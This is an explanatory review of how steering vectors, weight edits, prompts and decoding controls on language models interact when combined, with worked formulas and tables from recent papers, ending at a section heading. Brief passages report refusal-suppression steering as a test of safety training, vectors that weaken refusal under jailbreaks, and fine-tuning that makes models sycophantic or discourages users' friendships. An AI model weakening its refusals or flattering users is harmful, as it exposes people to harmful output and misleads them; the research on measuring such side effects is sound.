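# Combining several behavioural interventions on a language model without interference

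## Kinds of intervention and what interference between them means

A large language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which token is likely to come next. It also gives the model most of its habits, such as how often it insults people or invents facts and how long its answers are. Developers can change these habits afterwards without training a new model. An intervention is any deliberate change made for this purpose, whether to the trained model, its input or the way it picks tokens.

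Researchers have mostly developed these methods one at a time. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 papers and found that 22 addressed unsafe output or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. Few of the papers looked at what else the method changed.

Deployers usually want to change more than one behaviour of a model. For example, a company might run a customer-service assistant on an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. Some of the assistant's replies are toxic, it states falsehoods with confidence, and it takes four paragraphs to answer a yes-or-no question. The company finds one published method for reducing toxicity, another for increasing honesty and a third for making replies concise. Each method works in its own paper, but the papers mostly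 leave open whether all three still work when applied to the same model at the same time.

Some deployed language models already combine several controls. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) describes compression, which shrinks a model to make it cheaper to run, as nearly universal in deployments. An edit to a deployed model's weights will therefore usually be combined with at least one other change to them. Large developers also layer their safeguards. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) cites OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which describe combining measures inside the model with controls on user input, tool use and final output. There is less evidence that steering vectors, which act on a model's internal states, are used in practice. *EasySteer* (2025) presents serving software that applies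 several of them in one run and lets the operator choose whether conflicting vectors are added together or one takes priority. The existence of such software is little evidence of how many operators use it.

### Four places to act

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by where they act. A model with weights θ, written p_θ(x), assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt x.

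The easiest control to start with replaces the prompt x with a modified prompt σ(x) and leaves the model unchanged. The company might add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every user's message, asking the model to answer briefly and say plainly when it doesn't know something. Or it might add a few sample exchanges. This works even if the company can reach the model only through a vendor's interface. But these additions make the input longer. One safety prompt that Si and colleagues tested, a policy statement with two worked demonstrations, increased the average input for Llama 2 7B from 86 to 896 tokens.

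A change to the weights turns θ into θ′ and lasts until someone reverses it. Such changes include fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), knowledge edits (small changes meant to alter one stated fact), unlearning (changes meant to remove a body of knowledge) and compression. Some edits need no training. ProFS, a method for reducing toxicity, compares the model's internal states on toxic and non-toxic text, extracts the few directions V along which they differ most, and multiplies selected weight matrices by P = I − VVᵀ. This removes the part of those matrices' output that lies along the toxic directions. The edited model runs as fast as the original.

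Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. An intervention can change them while the model runs without changing its weights, so the effect ends when the operator turns the intervention off. Steering vectors are the standard example of this kind of intervention.

The remaining place to intervene is decoding, the step that uses the model's scores for candidate tokens to choose one. In one form of contrastive decoding, the operator runs the model a second time under a prompt that brings out the unwanted behaviour, then subtracts a multiple λ of the resulting scores z_ref from the ordinary scores z, giving z̃ = z − λz_ref. This makes tokens that score well under that prompt less likely. ROSE, a method of this type, increased the average response time from 8.6 to 19.3 seconds in Si and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 7B.

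Si and colleagues group weights and activations into a single "internal" level, but separating them is useful when studying combinations. Two weight changes are usually made one after the other, so the second modifies a model that the first has already changed, whereas two activation changes can be applied at the same time and removed separately.

### How a steering vector is made and applied

The usual recipe is short. Collect examples that show a trait and comparable examples that lack it, run the model on both sets, and record the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

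v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, built a conciseness vector from 540 pairs of prompts. One member of each pair was an ordinary instruction, and the other was the same instruction with a request such as "Be concise" on the end. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins, took the difference of the means, and rescaled it so that its norm, or length, was 1. To apply a vector, the operator adds it to the activation at the chosen layer while the model generates:

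h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation and α is the steering strength. The later layers then run as usual on h′ instead of h.

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and the averages were (3, 1) on concise examples and (1, 1) on ordinary ones. The difference is (2, 0), which rescales to v = (1, 0). Adding αv with α = 4 changes an activation of (0.5, 2) to (4.5, 2). A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction. Miehling and colleagues made a vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and applied it to Llama 2 7B at layer 15 with a strength of −10. In their example, a user describes herself as a renowned researcher with firm views and asks whether the model agrees with a claim. The unsteered model agreed with her, while the steered model replied that it had no personal opinions and described the lack of consensus.

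A value of α means little outside its own setting. Kang and colleagues tried strengths of 1 to 8 on Llama models and 10 to 80 on Qwen models because the raw vectors from the two families differ greatly in size.

Subtracting the averages cancels whatever the two sets of examples have in common, but leaves in any unintended differences between them. If the honest answers in the company's example set are also longer than the dishonest ones, the honesty vector will also push towards longer answers, which works against the conciseness vector. Methods differ in how much of this unintended difference they pick up, and *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for the side effects of steering, suggests that the right amount depends on the behaviour.

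### Off-target effects, interactions and order effects

Writers on the subject use "interference", "side effect", "entanglement" and "conflict" loosely for at least three problems, which require different measurements.

An off-target effect occurs when an intervention meant to control behaviour A also changes behaviour B. It needs only one intervention, so it can occur without a clash between interventions. For example, Si and colleagues gave Mistral 7B a standard safety system prompt and no other intervention. Its refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 67.5% to 90%, as intended, but its accuracy on BBQ, a test of whether answers rely on social stereotypes, fell from 0.867 to 0.768.

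Steering a model towards one behaviour often changes another. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and scored 67 behaviours each time. In 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, one behaviour's vector had a statistically significant effect on the other behaviour. The effect can also depend on which of the two behaviours is steered. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

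The company's conciseness vector may have unwanted side effects, even though it looks like the most harmless item on its list. Ong and colleagues cite earlier work in which a more concise model also came across as less expert. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that a conciseness vector raised the average success rate of attacks meant to elicit harmful answers, which is more worrying for a public-facing assistant.

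Fine-tuning can do the same thing, and the cause may lie in earlier training rather than in the intervention itself. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on documents about invented characters with two traits each. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. Training on the documents alone left the rate of the second trait at zero. But when the researchers then fine-tuned the models only on the rubber-duck style, the models began urging users to let friendships drift. Across three characters and two models, the trait left out of the fine-tuning appeared in 23% to 93% of replies to questions that probed for it. A system prompt asking only for the harmless trait also brought out the other one, at rates of 45% to 56%. These results show that a link between traits can stay hidden in a model until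 a particular intervention reveals it, but they don't measure how often ordinary training data creates such links, because the researchers planted these on purpose.

An interaction, by contrast, takes two interventions. It is the gap between what they do jointly and what their separate effects would add up to. Let y(none) be the score on some behaviour with no control, y(A) and y(B) the scores with one control each, and y(A,B) the score with both. The joint effect is y(A,B) − y(none). The separate effects are y(A) − y(none) and y(B) − y(none). Taking the separate effects away from the joint one leaves the interaction contrast:

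I = y(A,B) − y(A) − y(B) + y(none)

The formula comes from epidemiology. VanderWeele and Knol's *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) uses it to test whether smoking and asbestos together raise the risk of lung cancer by more than the sum of their separate contributions. In medical research, a two-by-two factorial trial provides the four numbers that the contrast needs, one from each group of patients: those who receive treatment A, treatment B, both or neither (Walter and Belo, *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, 2023).

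Suppose the assistant's rate of toxic replies to a set of provocative prompts is 0.40. The rate falls to 0.20 with a detoxifying system prompt alone, 0.20 with a steering vector against toxicity alone, and 0.10 with both. Each control alone lowers the rate by 0.20, so additivity, the assumption that effects sum, predicts a rate of 0.00 with both. The contrast is I = 0.10 − 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.40 = +0.10. The positive value means the pair reduced toxicity less than predicted. Whether the controls interact depends on the scale, however, and VanderWeele and Knol note that if both factors have any effect, there must be an interaction on some scale.

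A combination can also fall short of a prediction without doing harm. The two controls together still work better than either one alone, so the company should probably keep both. Interference is narrower. It is an off-target effect or an interaction that makes a combination worse at one of its aims than the control for that aim would be alone. It can occur without any interaction. Suppose the detoxifying vector again lowers the toxic-reply rate from 0.40 to 0.20, but an honesty prompt, used alone, raises it to 0.50. With both, the rate is 0.30. The contrast is 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.50 + 0.40 = 0, so the effects are perfectly additive. But the toxic-reply rate is still 50% higher than with the vector alone, and a deployer who checked only for interactions would miss this.

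Measured interactions range from slight to drastic. Si and colleagues tried eight combinations on Llama 2 7B, each with one control on the prompt, one on the activations and one on decoding. For one combination, the separate gains on a multiple-choice truthfulness test predicted a score of 0.375, and the actual score was 0.362. Another combined a system prompt, an activation edit against bias and a decoding method called DoLa. Each alone had shifted accuracy on the stereotype test by 0.04 or less. Adding up those shifts predicts 0.454, but the combination scored 0.095. Nobody would deploy this combination, because the activation edit alone had already wrecked the quality of the model's open-ended answers. And since all three controls were applied at once, the result doesn't show which pair interfered.

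Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used gradient descent to find two steering vectors that each worked well for a different task, but whose sum steered the model towards a third, unrelated task. Because Hewitt searched for vectors with this property, one could object that vectors computed from mean differences are more natural and would behave better. Hewitt rejects that distinction and asks anyone who relies on it to define "natural". The experiment shows that adding two steering vectors is not guaranteed to combine their behaviours, but it does not show how often this fails for mean-difference vectors.

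An order effect is a difference in outcome caused only by the order in which interventions are applied. Kolbeinsson and colleagues measure it by applying the same two interventions in both orders and taking the absolute difference in score, |y(A then B) − y(B then A)|. In their experiments on Llama 3 8B, pruning (setting a share of the weights to zero) destroyed newly edited facts much faster when it came after fine-tuning edits than before them.

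Some combinations cannot have an order effect. When an operator adds several steering vectors at one layer, the activation becomes h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂, and the sum is the same in any order, as *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) notes of its own baseline. The order of vectors at different layers is fixed, because the earlier layer always runs first. Order effects arise mainly from changes to the weights and from the order of instructions within a prompt. In those cases y(A,B) depends on the order in which A and B are applied, so each order has its own interaction contrast.

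## Measuring each intervention alone before combining

Testing only the combination gives one of the four scores needed for the interaction contrast. If the model's answers become less accurate, a deployer can't tell whether the interventions interfere with each other or one of them reduces accuracy on its own, and the two problems need different fixes.

### One row for each intervention

The three missing scores can go in a table with a row for each intervention, a top row for the unmodified model, and a column for each behaviour of concern, whether or not any intervention targets it. For the customer-service assistant, the rows might be a detoxifying edit, an honesty vector and a conciseness vector. The columns would include the targeted behaviours (toxicity, factual accuracy and length) as well as refusal of harmful requests, sycophancy and coherence. All rows need the same prompts, decoding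 settings and judge, so that differences between them reflect the interventions.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report enough numbers for a small table of this kind in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. Their example is a therapy chatbot that should be warm towards patients without being sycophantic. They built one vector for each trait and measured both traits, in per cent, under each vector alone.

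| | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Sycophancy vector, strength −1 | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Warmth vector, strength +1 | 84.5 | 66.0 |

The sycophancy vector nearly halved sycophancy, but it also took 35 points off warmth. With both vectors on, warmth was 30.0. Adding the vectors' separate effects to the baseline gives 26.5 + 66.0 − 61.5 = 31.0, so the interaction is only −1.0, which is small enough to be noise. Almost all the lost warmth is therefore an off-target effect of the sycophancy vector, and the repair should target that vector's overlap with warmth. Without the separate measurements, the loss could be mistaken for the two vectors cancelling each other.

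Reading down a column also shows harms that add up. Two interventions that each lower accuracy by four points may both look acceptable alone, but together they lower it by eight if their effects are additive.

### Setting the strength of one vector

A steering vector can run at any strength, but a row records only one, so the deployer has to choose a strength before filling in the row. Deployers usually do this with a sweep, running the model at a series of negative and positive strengths and plotting the score for the target behaviour. For a usable vector, the curve rises steadily through zero. Further out, it flattens or turns back down, and adding strength no longer helps.

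Ogasawara and colleagues turn the sweep into a calibration. They use multiple-choice questions with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The score f(α) at strength α is the average gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers. They then look for the interval [A, B] that contains zero and makes this quantity as small as possible:

Loss(A, B) = ½(|f_min − f(A)| + |f_max − f(B)|) + γ(1 − (f(B) − f(A)) / (B − A))

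Here f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest scores in the sweep. The part before γ penalises endpoints whose scores fall short of those extremes. The part that γ multiplies shrinks as the climb from A to B gets steeper, which keeps flat stretches out of the interval. The researchers set γ to 0.1 and got much the same intervals with values up to 0.3.

Suppose a sweep gives scores of −2.0, −1.9, 0, 2.0 and 1.2 at strengths of −1, −0.6, 0, 0.5 and 1. The full range [−1, 1] has a loss of 0.34 because the score at +1 is well below the peak. Lowering the upper limit to 0.5 reduces the loss to −0.17. Raising the lower limit to −0.6 reduces it further, to −0.20, because the curve is almost flat below that point. The chosen interval is therefore [−0.6, 0.5], roughly the same as the one reported for a real power-seeking vector.

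The last step relabels the strengths so that A becomes −1 and B becomes +1, with even spacing between them. A setting of +1 then means the largest useful positive strength for any vector, whatever its length. Some earlier work instead rescaled all the vectors in a set together, so adding a wealth-seeking vector changed the effective strength of the sycophancy vector. With even spacing, the new zero falls at the midpoint of the interval. For [−0.6, 0.5] that is a raw strength of −0.05, which hardly matters, but for [−0.8, 1.3] it is 0.25, a quarter of the full vector. The unmodified model therefore needs its own row, and setting zero shouldn't be used in its place.

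Calibration helps, but it doesn't guarantee a gain over the unsteered model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.0% on truthfulness without steering. Steering it for truthfulness, lower toxicity and less bias reduced the score to 43.5% with uncalibrated vectors and 54.0% with calibrated ones.

Multiple-choice scores also can't detect broken prose, and Ogasawara and colleagues set no minimum for prose quality. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered summaries written by models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, at strengths from −5 to 5, and found that quality fell substantially beyond 2 in either direction. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, more often with a sentiment vector than with a readability vector, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the steered trait. Larger models degraded less.

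Some vectors have no usable range of strengths. When Braun and colleagues steered Llama 8B towards toxicity, which its safety training suppresses, toxicity barely changed below a strength of 2, but the quality of its summaries dropped sharply above 1.

A coherence floor deals with this by ruling out any strength at which the text becomes incoherent. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) had a language model rate coherence from 0 to 100 and accepted only settings that averaged at least 75. Earlier studies generally used 50. For each vector, they tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers. Among the settings that met the floor, they kept the one with the strongest trait, then searched around it in steps of 0.1. The initial search used only five questions per setting, which limits computation but makes the results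 noisy. Such a floor should catch repetition, but it may well miss invented facts, which can be fluent, so the deployer still needs to measure accuracy at the strength they choose.

Even with this tuning, some of the 36 style vectors that Subbiah and colleagues tested barely worked. Bullet points and a formal tone were easy to induce in both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the least effective in both. When a vector failed, Qwen's output was more often incoherent, and Llama's more often showed no trace of the trait. A vector that does nothing useful alone is a poor candidate for a combination, and it takes less work to discover this by testing the vector alone than by building a combination of four that fails.

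A setting that works on one task may also fail on another. Subbiah and colleagues tuned their vectors on short questions, such as how to get better at public speaking, and then used the same settings for writing summaries and emails. Many traits weakened, more of them in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and a structure with headers transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became much stronger. Some of this gap may come from the measurement, because a different judge scored the summaries and emails on a different scale. Either way, the customer-service company should run its sweep on customer-service questions, with the judge it means to use later.

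### Side effects across nine safety perspectives

*SteeringSafety*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is in effect a large table of this kind. Its columns are 18 datasets in nine groups, which the researchers call perspectives:

- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias, or agreement with toxic statements about groups
- implicit bias, or reliance on stereotypes
- intrinsic hallucination, where an answer contradicts the text supplied with the question
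- extrinsic hallucination, where an answer contains unsupported claims
- social behaviours, namely sycophancy, favouring a brand, claiming human traits and trying to keep the user talking
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and quietly changing the meaning of a user's text
- normative judgement, which covers commonsense morality and political views

The rows come from five steering methods on three models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Three of the methods, DIM, ACE and CAA, start from a difference of means, as in the usual recipe. CAA adds this vector to the activations. DIM removes the part of the activations that lies along it. ACE removes that part too, but then sets it to its average level in the examples without the trait. The other two methods add the direction of greatest variation, which PCA finds in the activations themselves and LAT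 finds in the differences between random pairs of them. The researchers used each method to reduce the two kinds of bias and the two kinds of hallucination, and to suppress refusal.

They summarise each row with two numbers. Write y for a dataset's score without steering and y′ for its score with steering, both between 0 and 1. Effectiveness is the average, over the datasets for the target behaviour, of

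(y′ − y) / (1 − y)

This is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. A rise from 0.80 to 0.85 counts as 25%, while a rise from 0.40 to 0.45 counts as about 8%. Entanglement, the benchmark's word for the total off-target effect, is calculated over all the other datasets:

√(average of (y′ − y)²)

If three other datasets change by −0.10, +0.02 and 0, entanglement is about 0.06. Squaring the changes gives most of the weight to the largest one and discards the sign, so an improvement counts as much as a loss of the same size. The researchers therefore split the squared total into harmful and beneficial changes, and found that harmful changes made up 84.3% of it.

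The table below gives average entanglement in percentage points, with the harmful share of the squared total in brackets. It leaves out political views, for which neither direction counts as harm, so the last column covers only morality.

| Steering target | Refusal | Hallucination | Bias | Social behaviours | Reasoning | Epistemic integrity | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress refusal | – | 3.2 (72%) | 2.8 (88%) | 12.9 (99%) | 0.9 (93%) | 6.6 (30%) | 9.7 (92%) |
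| Reduce hallucination | 0.8 (70%) | – | 2.9 (83%) | 4.2 (62%) | 1.1 (91%) | 3.1 (61%) | 6.9 (90%) |
| Reduce bias | 0.7 (87%) | 2.2 (52%) | – | 3.7 (67%) | 0.8 (85%) | 3.1 (76%) | 3.4 (93%) |

Some individual changes were much larger than the averages. Social behaviours degraded by up to 76%, and suppressing refusal degraded commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, with Gemma and Llama moving in opposite directions. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% throughout.

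The row with the biggest side effects, refusal suppression, is the one least like what a deployer would plan to do. Suppressing refusal is an attack on a model's safety training, and the researchers included it to test how well that training holds up. They didn't test the reverse because earlier work had found that pushing a model towards refusal makes it refuse everything. The other two rows are a better guide for someone combining helpful controls, and they also show side effects, though smaller ones.

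The social-behaviour scores are also the least reliable in the benchmark. Each of those tests has about 110 prompts, and GPT-4o judges the replies. Its agreement with human raters on these tests averages 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judges of extrinsic hallucination and refusal score 0.86 and 0.92, respectively. The researchers treat the social-behaviour results as indicative trends.

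In the main experiments, Llama gave no valid answer to about two-thirds of the political questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the two permitted answers instead of reading its text. If they had scored the text, a formatting fault could have looked like a change of opinion.

The benchmark's default setting includes a filter, based on KL divergence, that discards the most disruptive settings. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical:

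D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The researchers compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering on ordinary, harmless instructions, and rejected any combination of layer and strength where the average divergence exceeded 0.1. If a model originally gives two tokens a 50% chance each, a shift to 70% and 30% has a divergence of about 0.09 and passes, while a shift to 75% and 25% has a divergence of about 0.14 and fails. Removing the filter made steering more effective against refusal and hallucination but often more than doubled entanglement. The swings in political views under hallucination steering were also largest without it. The filter is therefore worth having, but it only checks that the model behaves normally at one token position on harmless instructions, and a model can pass while becoming more sycophantic.

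The name of a behaviour isn't enough to predict its row in the table. On Llama, CAA and PCA both reduced extrinsic hallucination, but PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination while CAA made it worse. Steering Llama towards better moral judgement with ACE or CAA increased both kinds of bias, though most people would guess the opposite. Each row therefore applies only to a particular vector on a particular model, and a deployer who changes either has to measure again. This is practical, since one full evaluation took one to three hours on a single GPU.

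A deployer also should not choose vectors by dividing effectiveness by entanglement, as the benchmark does in one comparison, because a vector that does very little of anything can still score well. LAT scored above 7 on that ratio for reducing bias in Gemma and Qwen, among the best results reported, although no method reached even 20% effectiveness on bias.

Steering does not always have off-target effects. In the summaries that Braun and colleagues measured, steering for topic, sentiment or readability generally did not change the other properties. The exception was toxicity steering, which made the sentiment of Qwen 32B's summaries more negative, although sentiment steering did not make them more toxic. But these four broad properties of text did not include the behaviours that changed most in *SteeringSafety*.

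### Steering only on relevant prompts

If a steering vector is useful only on some prompts, it can be left off for the rest. Conditional steering does this with a second vector, the condition vector. The software computes the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and the condition vector, and applies the steering vector only if the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold. The operator sets the threshold beforehand, using examples of prompts that should and shouldn't trigger steering.

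*SteeringSafety* used this gate in place of the KL filter. It worked best for refusal, where the methods were as effective as they had been without the filter, while entanglement stayed near its level with the filter. For hallucination, conditional steering was typically the most effective setting and added only a little entanglement.

It did worse on bias. The researchers say the gate opens too often because bias questions resemble the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold. That explanation may be incomplete, because on Llama's stereotype questions the gates scored 0.96 to 0.97 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. A gate that separates stereotype questions from ordinary instructions this well can still open for other multiple-choice questions that weren't used to set it.

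Some harm also persisted with the gate in place. Conditional steering against intrinsic hallucination left Llama partially jailbroken, far more explicitly biased and less moral. On Qwen, steering against bias sharply reduced accuracy on questions whose supplied text contradicts itself, and reducing implicit bias could worsen explicit bias. Even a perfect gate would prevent side effects only on prompts for which it stays shut. On a relevant prompt, the vector acts with all its side effects, and if the prompt opens the gates of two vectors, both act at once.

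### Columns that match real use

A side effect can also go unmeasured because the table's columns cover the wrong situations. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They made the training data by having GPT-4o rewrite each chatbot reply in 1,617 real conversations, with instructions to make it warmer without changing its meaning or facts.

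The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four question sets. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The gap grew to 11 points when users added a false belief to the question ("I think the answer is London"), and to 11.9 points when they said they were sad.

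Standard tests showed almost none of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, apart from an 8.6-point drop in general knowledge for Llama 8B, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. Reasoning scores barely changed in *SteeringSafety* either. Deployers are most likely to have general-ability benchmarks at hand, but these seem to be among the least informative for detecting such changes.

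Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so warmth is the likelier cause. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The customer-service company should still watch that correlation, since it wants shorter replies.

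A system prompt asking for warmth had similar effects to fine-tuning for it, but they were weaker and less consistent. In the table from Ogasawara and colleagues, the warmth vector did not change sycophancy, which stayed at about 85%, although a score that high had little room to rise. A fine-tuned model, a prompt and a vector that all aim at warmth therefore each need their own row of measurements.

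Refusal of harmful requests belongs in every table, even when the interventions all target something else. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) used jailbreak attempts and found that vectors built for other behaviours can weaken or strengthen a model's refusal, depending on the behaviour. Li and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the steering vectors and the directions in the model's activations that carry refusal. In SteeringSafety, which used plain harmful requests, steering against bias or hallucination changed refusal by less than one point on average, so testing only plain requests could miss the problem.

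## Checking steering vectors for conflict before adding them

A deployer who has measured each steering vector alone can run two more checks before generating any text with the vectors combined. They are the norm of each vector at each layer and the cosine similarity of each pair:

cos(v₁, v₂) = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

The dot product v₁ · v₂ multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, and ‖v‖ is the norm of v. For a handful of vectors, the calculation takes seconds.

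### What overlap does to a sum

Suppose u and v both have length 1 and their cosine is c. The distance that their sum pushes an activation along u is

(u + v) · u = u · u + v · u = 1 + c

and the push along v is the same. Orthogonal vectors (c = 0) each keep their full push of 1. A negative cosine weakens both pushes and a positive one strengthens both.

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured vectors for five conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B. The concise and expert vectors had a cosine of −0.45, so adding them as unit vectors leaves each with only 55% of its original strength along its own direction. The casual and empathetic vectors had a cosine of 0.46, so adding them raises each to 146%, which may be too strong if the deployer tuned each vector separately.

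Increasing both strengths can correct the concise–expert pair, but it disturbs the model more than an orthogonal pair would for the same intended effect. Multiplying each vector by 1/0.55, or about 1.8, restores both pushes to 1. The sum then has a length of 1.91, whereas two orthogonal vectors would give the same pushes with a length of 1.41.

The signs of the strengths matter too. If a company wants replies that are empathetic but not casual, it subtracts the casual vector, which turns the cosine of 0.46 into −0.46 and cuts each push to 0.54. It is therefore safest to do the calculation on w = αv, the vector as the software will actually add it. For two such vectors of any length, the share of its own push that w₁ keeps is

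1 + c ‖w₂‖ / ‖w₁‖

With three or more vectors, each extra one contributes another term of the same form.

If two steering vectors have a negative cosine c and differ in length, adding them can reverse the shorter vector's effect instead of only weakening it. Suppose the cosine is −0.45 and one vector is 2.8 times longer than the other. In units of the shorter vector's length, the sum's component along that vector is 1 − 2.8 × 0.45 = −0.26, so the combination pushes the model slightly away from the behaviour the shorter vector was meant to strengthen. The longer vector keeps 84% of its push, so a deployer who tested only its behaviour would notice little. The reversal happens whenever the ratio of the longer length to the shorter exceeds 1/|c|, which is about 2.2 here.

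### Norms at each layer

The ratio of 2.8 comes from personality-trait vectors rather than the tone vectors. Ghasemi and colleagues also measured these in the same model, and at layer 7 the longest was 2.8 times the length of the shortest. The ratio was 1.4 at layer 14 and 1.6 at layer 21. The table applies these ratios to a hypothetical pair of vectors with a cosine of −0.45.

| Ratio of lengths | Push kept by the shorter vector | Push kept by the longer vector |
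|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1.4 (layer 14) | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 1.6 (layer 21) | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 2.8 (layer 7) | −0.26 | 0.84 |

The trait with the longest vector changed with depth, so a combination could favour one trait at layer 7 and another at layer 21. The trait vectors differed most in length in the early layers, while Kang and colleagues found that their language, jailbreak and conciseness vectors started out similar in length and diverged later, with conciseness staying short. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the cosine between vectors also changes with depth, and the same pair of tones could be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Deployers therefore need to check both lengths and cosines at every layer they are considering.

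Rescaling every vector to length 1 removes the imbalance but doesn't make the vectors equally effective. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference behind a vector and how well steering produced the behaviour. The formula should use each vector's length at the strength chosen in the single-vector sweep.

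Steering vectors can be much longer than the changes in activation that prompts normally produce. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied two function vectors, which they built from the outputs of selected attention heads to make a model perform a task. One made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and the other made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. They compared each vector with the typical change in activation between a prompt whose examples demonstrated the task and one whose examples were scrambled. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as that change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the size of that change, they had little effect. The researchers had picked settings where steering was strong, so these figures may be higher than usual, but they show that one vector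 can push a model's activations far outside their ordinary range before anyone adds another.

### Accumulated norm and directional overlap

In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) examined what happens inside a model when several vectors make it produce nonsense. Deng built vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism, each from a single pair of prompts, and added all three to Qwen3.5 4B at every layer from 9 to 20. Deng measured the damage with perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 15 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 15 tokens. Perplexity was 15 without steering, 22 at a strength of 0.05, 100 at 0.1 and about 80,000 at 0.3.

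Deng attributes the collapse to accumulated norm and directional overlap. Norm accumulates because each layer passes on its input plus its own output, so vectors added at successive layers add up. At a strength of 0.5, the first steered layer increased the norm of the activations by only 9%, but by layer 18 the norm was 3.4 times its normal value. On a test prompt, the probability of the model's most likely next token fell from 43% to 11%. A vector that is small relative to the activations at one layer can therefore still badly disrupt the model when the software adds it at twelve layers.

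The evidence for directional overlap is harder to interpret. With one vector switched on, the final activation had a cosine of 0.64 to 0.66 with that vector's direction. With all three on, the cosines fell to between 0.38 and 0.43. The vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.74 to 0.87, and Deng attributes the drop to their shared part building up while the distinctive part of each gets lost. But three unit vectors with the cosines Deng reports at layer 14 add up to a vector whose cosine with each of them is at least 0.93, so the sum should have aligned the activation with all three at least as well as a single vector does. Deng also did not hold the norm fixed in this test, so the surge in norm may explain part of the drop.

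A later comparison did control the norm. GEMS, Deng's remedy, restores the original norm after every addition. It also makes the vectors orthogonal before adding them, adds them only to the attention output, and reduces their strength towards the edges of the layer range. Deng removed these safeguards in turn and tested the model on 50 school mathematics problems.

| Condition | Problems solved |
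|---|---|
| No steering | 92% |
| Three vectors, all safeguards | 98% |
| Vectors left overlapping | 92% |
| No fading of strength | 96% |
| Vectors added to the whole layer's output | 4% |
| Plain addition, no safeguards | 4% |

The gap between 92% and 98% is only three problems, so only the two collapses mean much. Overlap alone caused neither. When the vectors were left overlapping but the other safeguards were in place, the model solved as many problems as it did without steering. The mix of traits suffered, though. One direction dominated the others, and the prose stayed grammatical but drifted into philosophical musing. Excess norm is the most likely cause of the collapse under plain addition, though Deng never removed the norm safeguard alone. The model also collapsed when the vectors were added to the whole layer's output, even with the norm restored, so controlling the norm isn't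 always enough.

These results come from three vectors and mostly from one small model, but they suggest that the two checks identify different risks. Too large a norm can make the output less coherent. Overlap between vectors can upset the balance between traits, and a coherence score is unlikely to detect that imbalance.

### Overlap that comes from the examples

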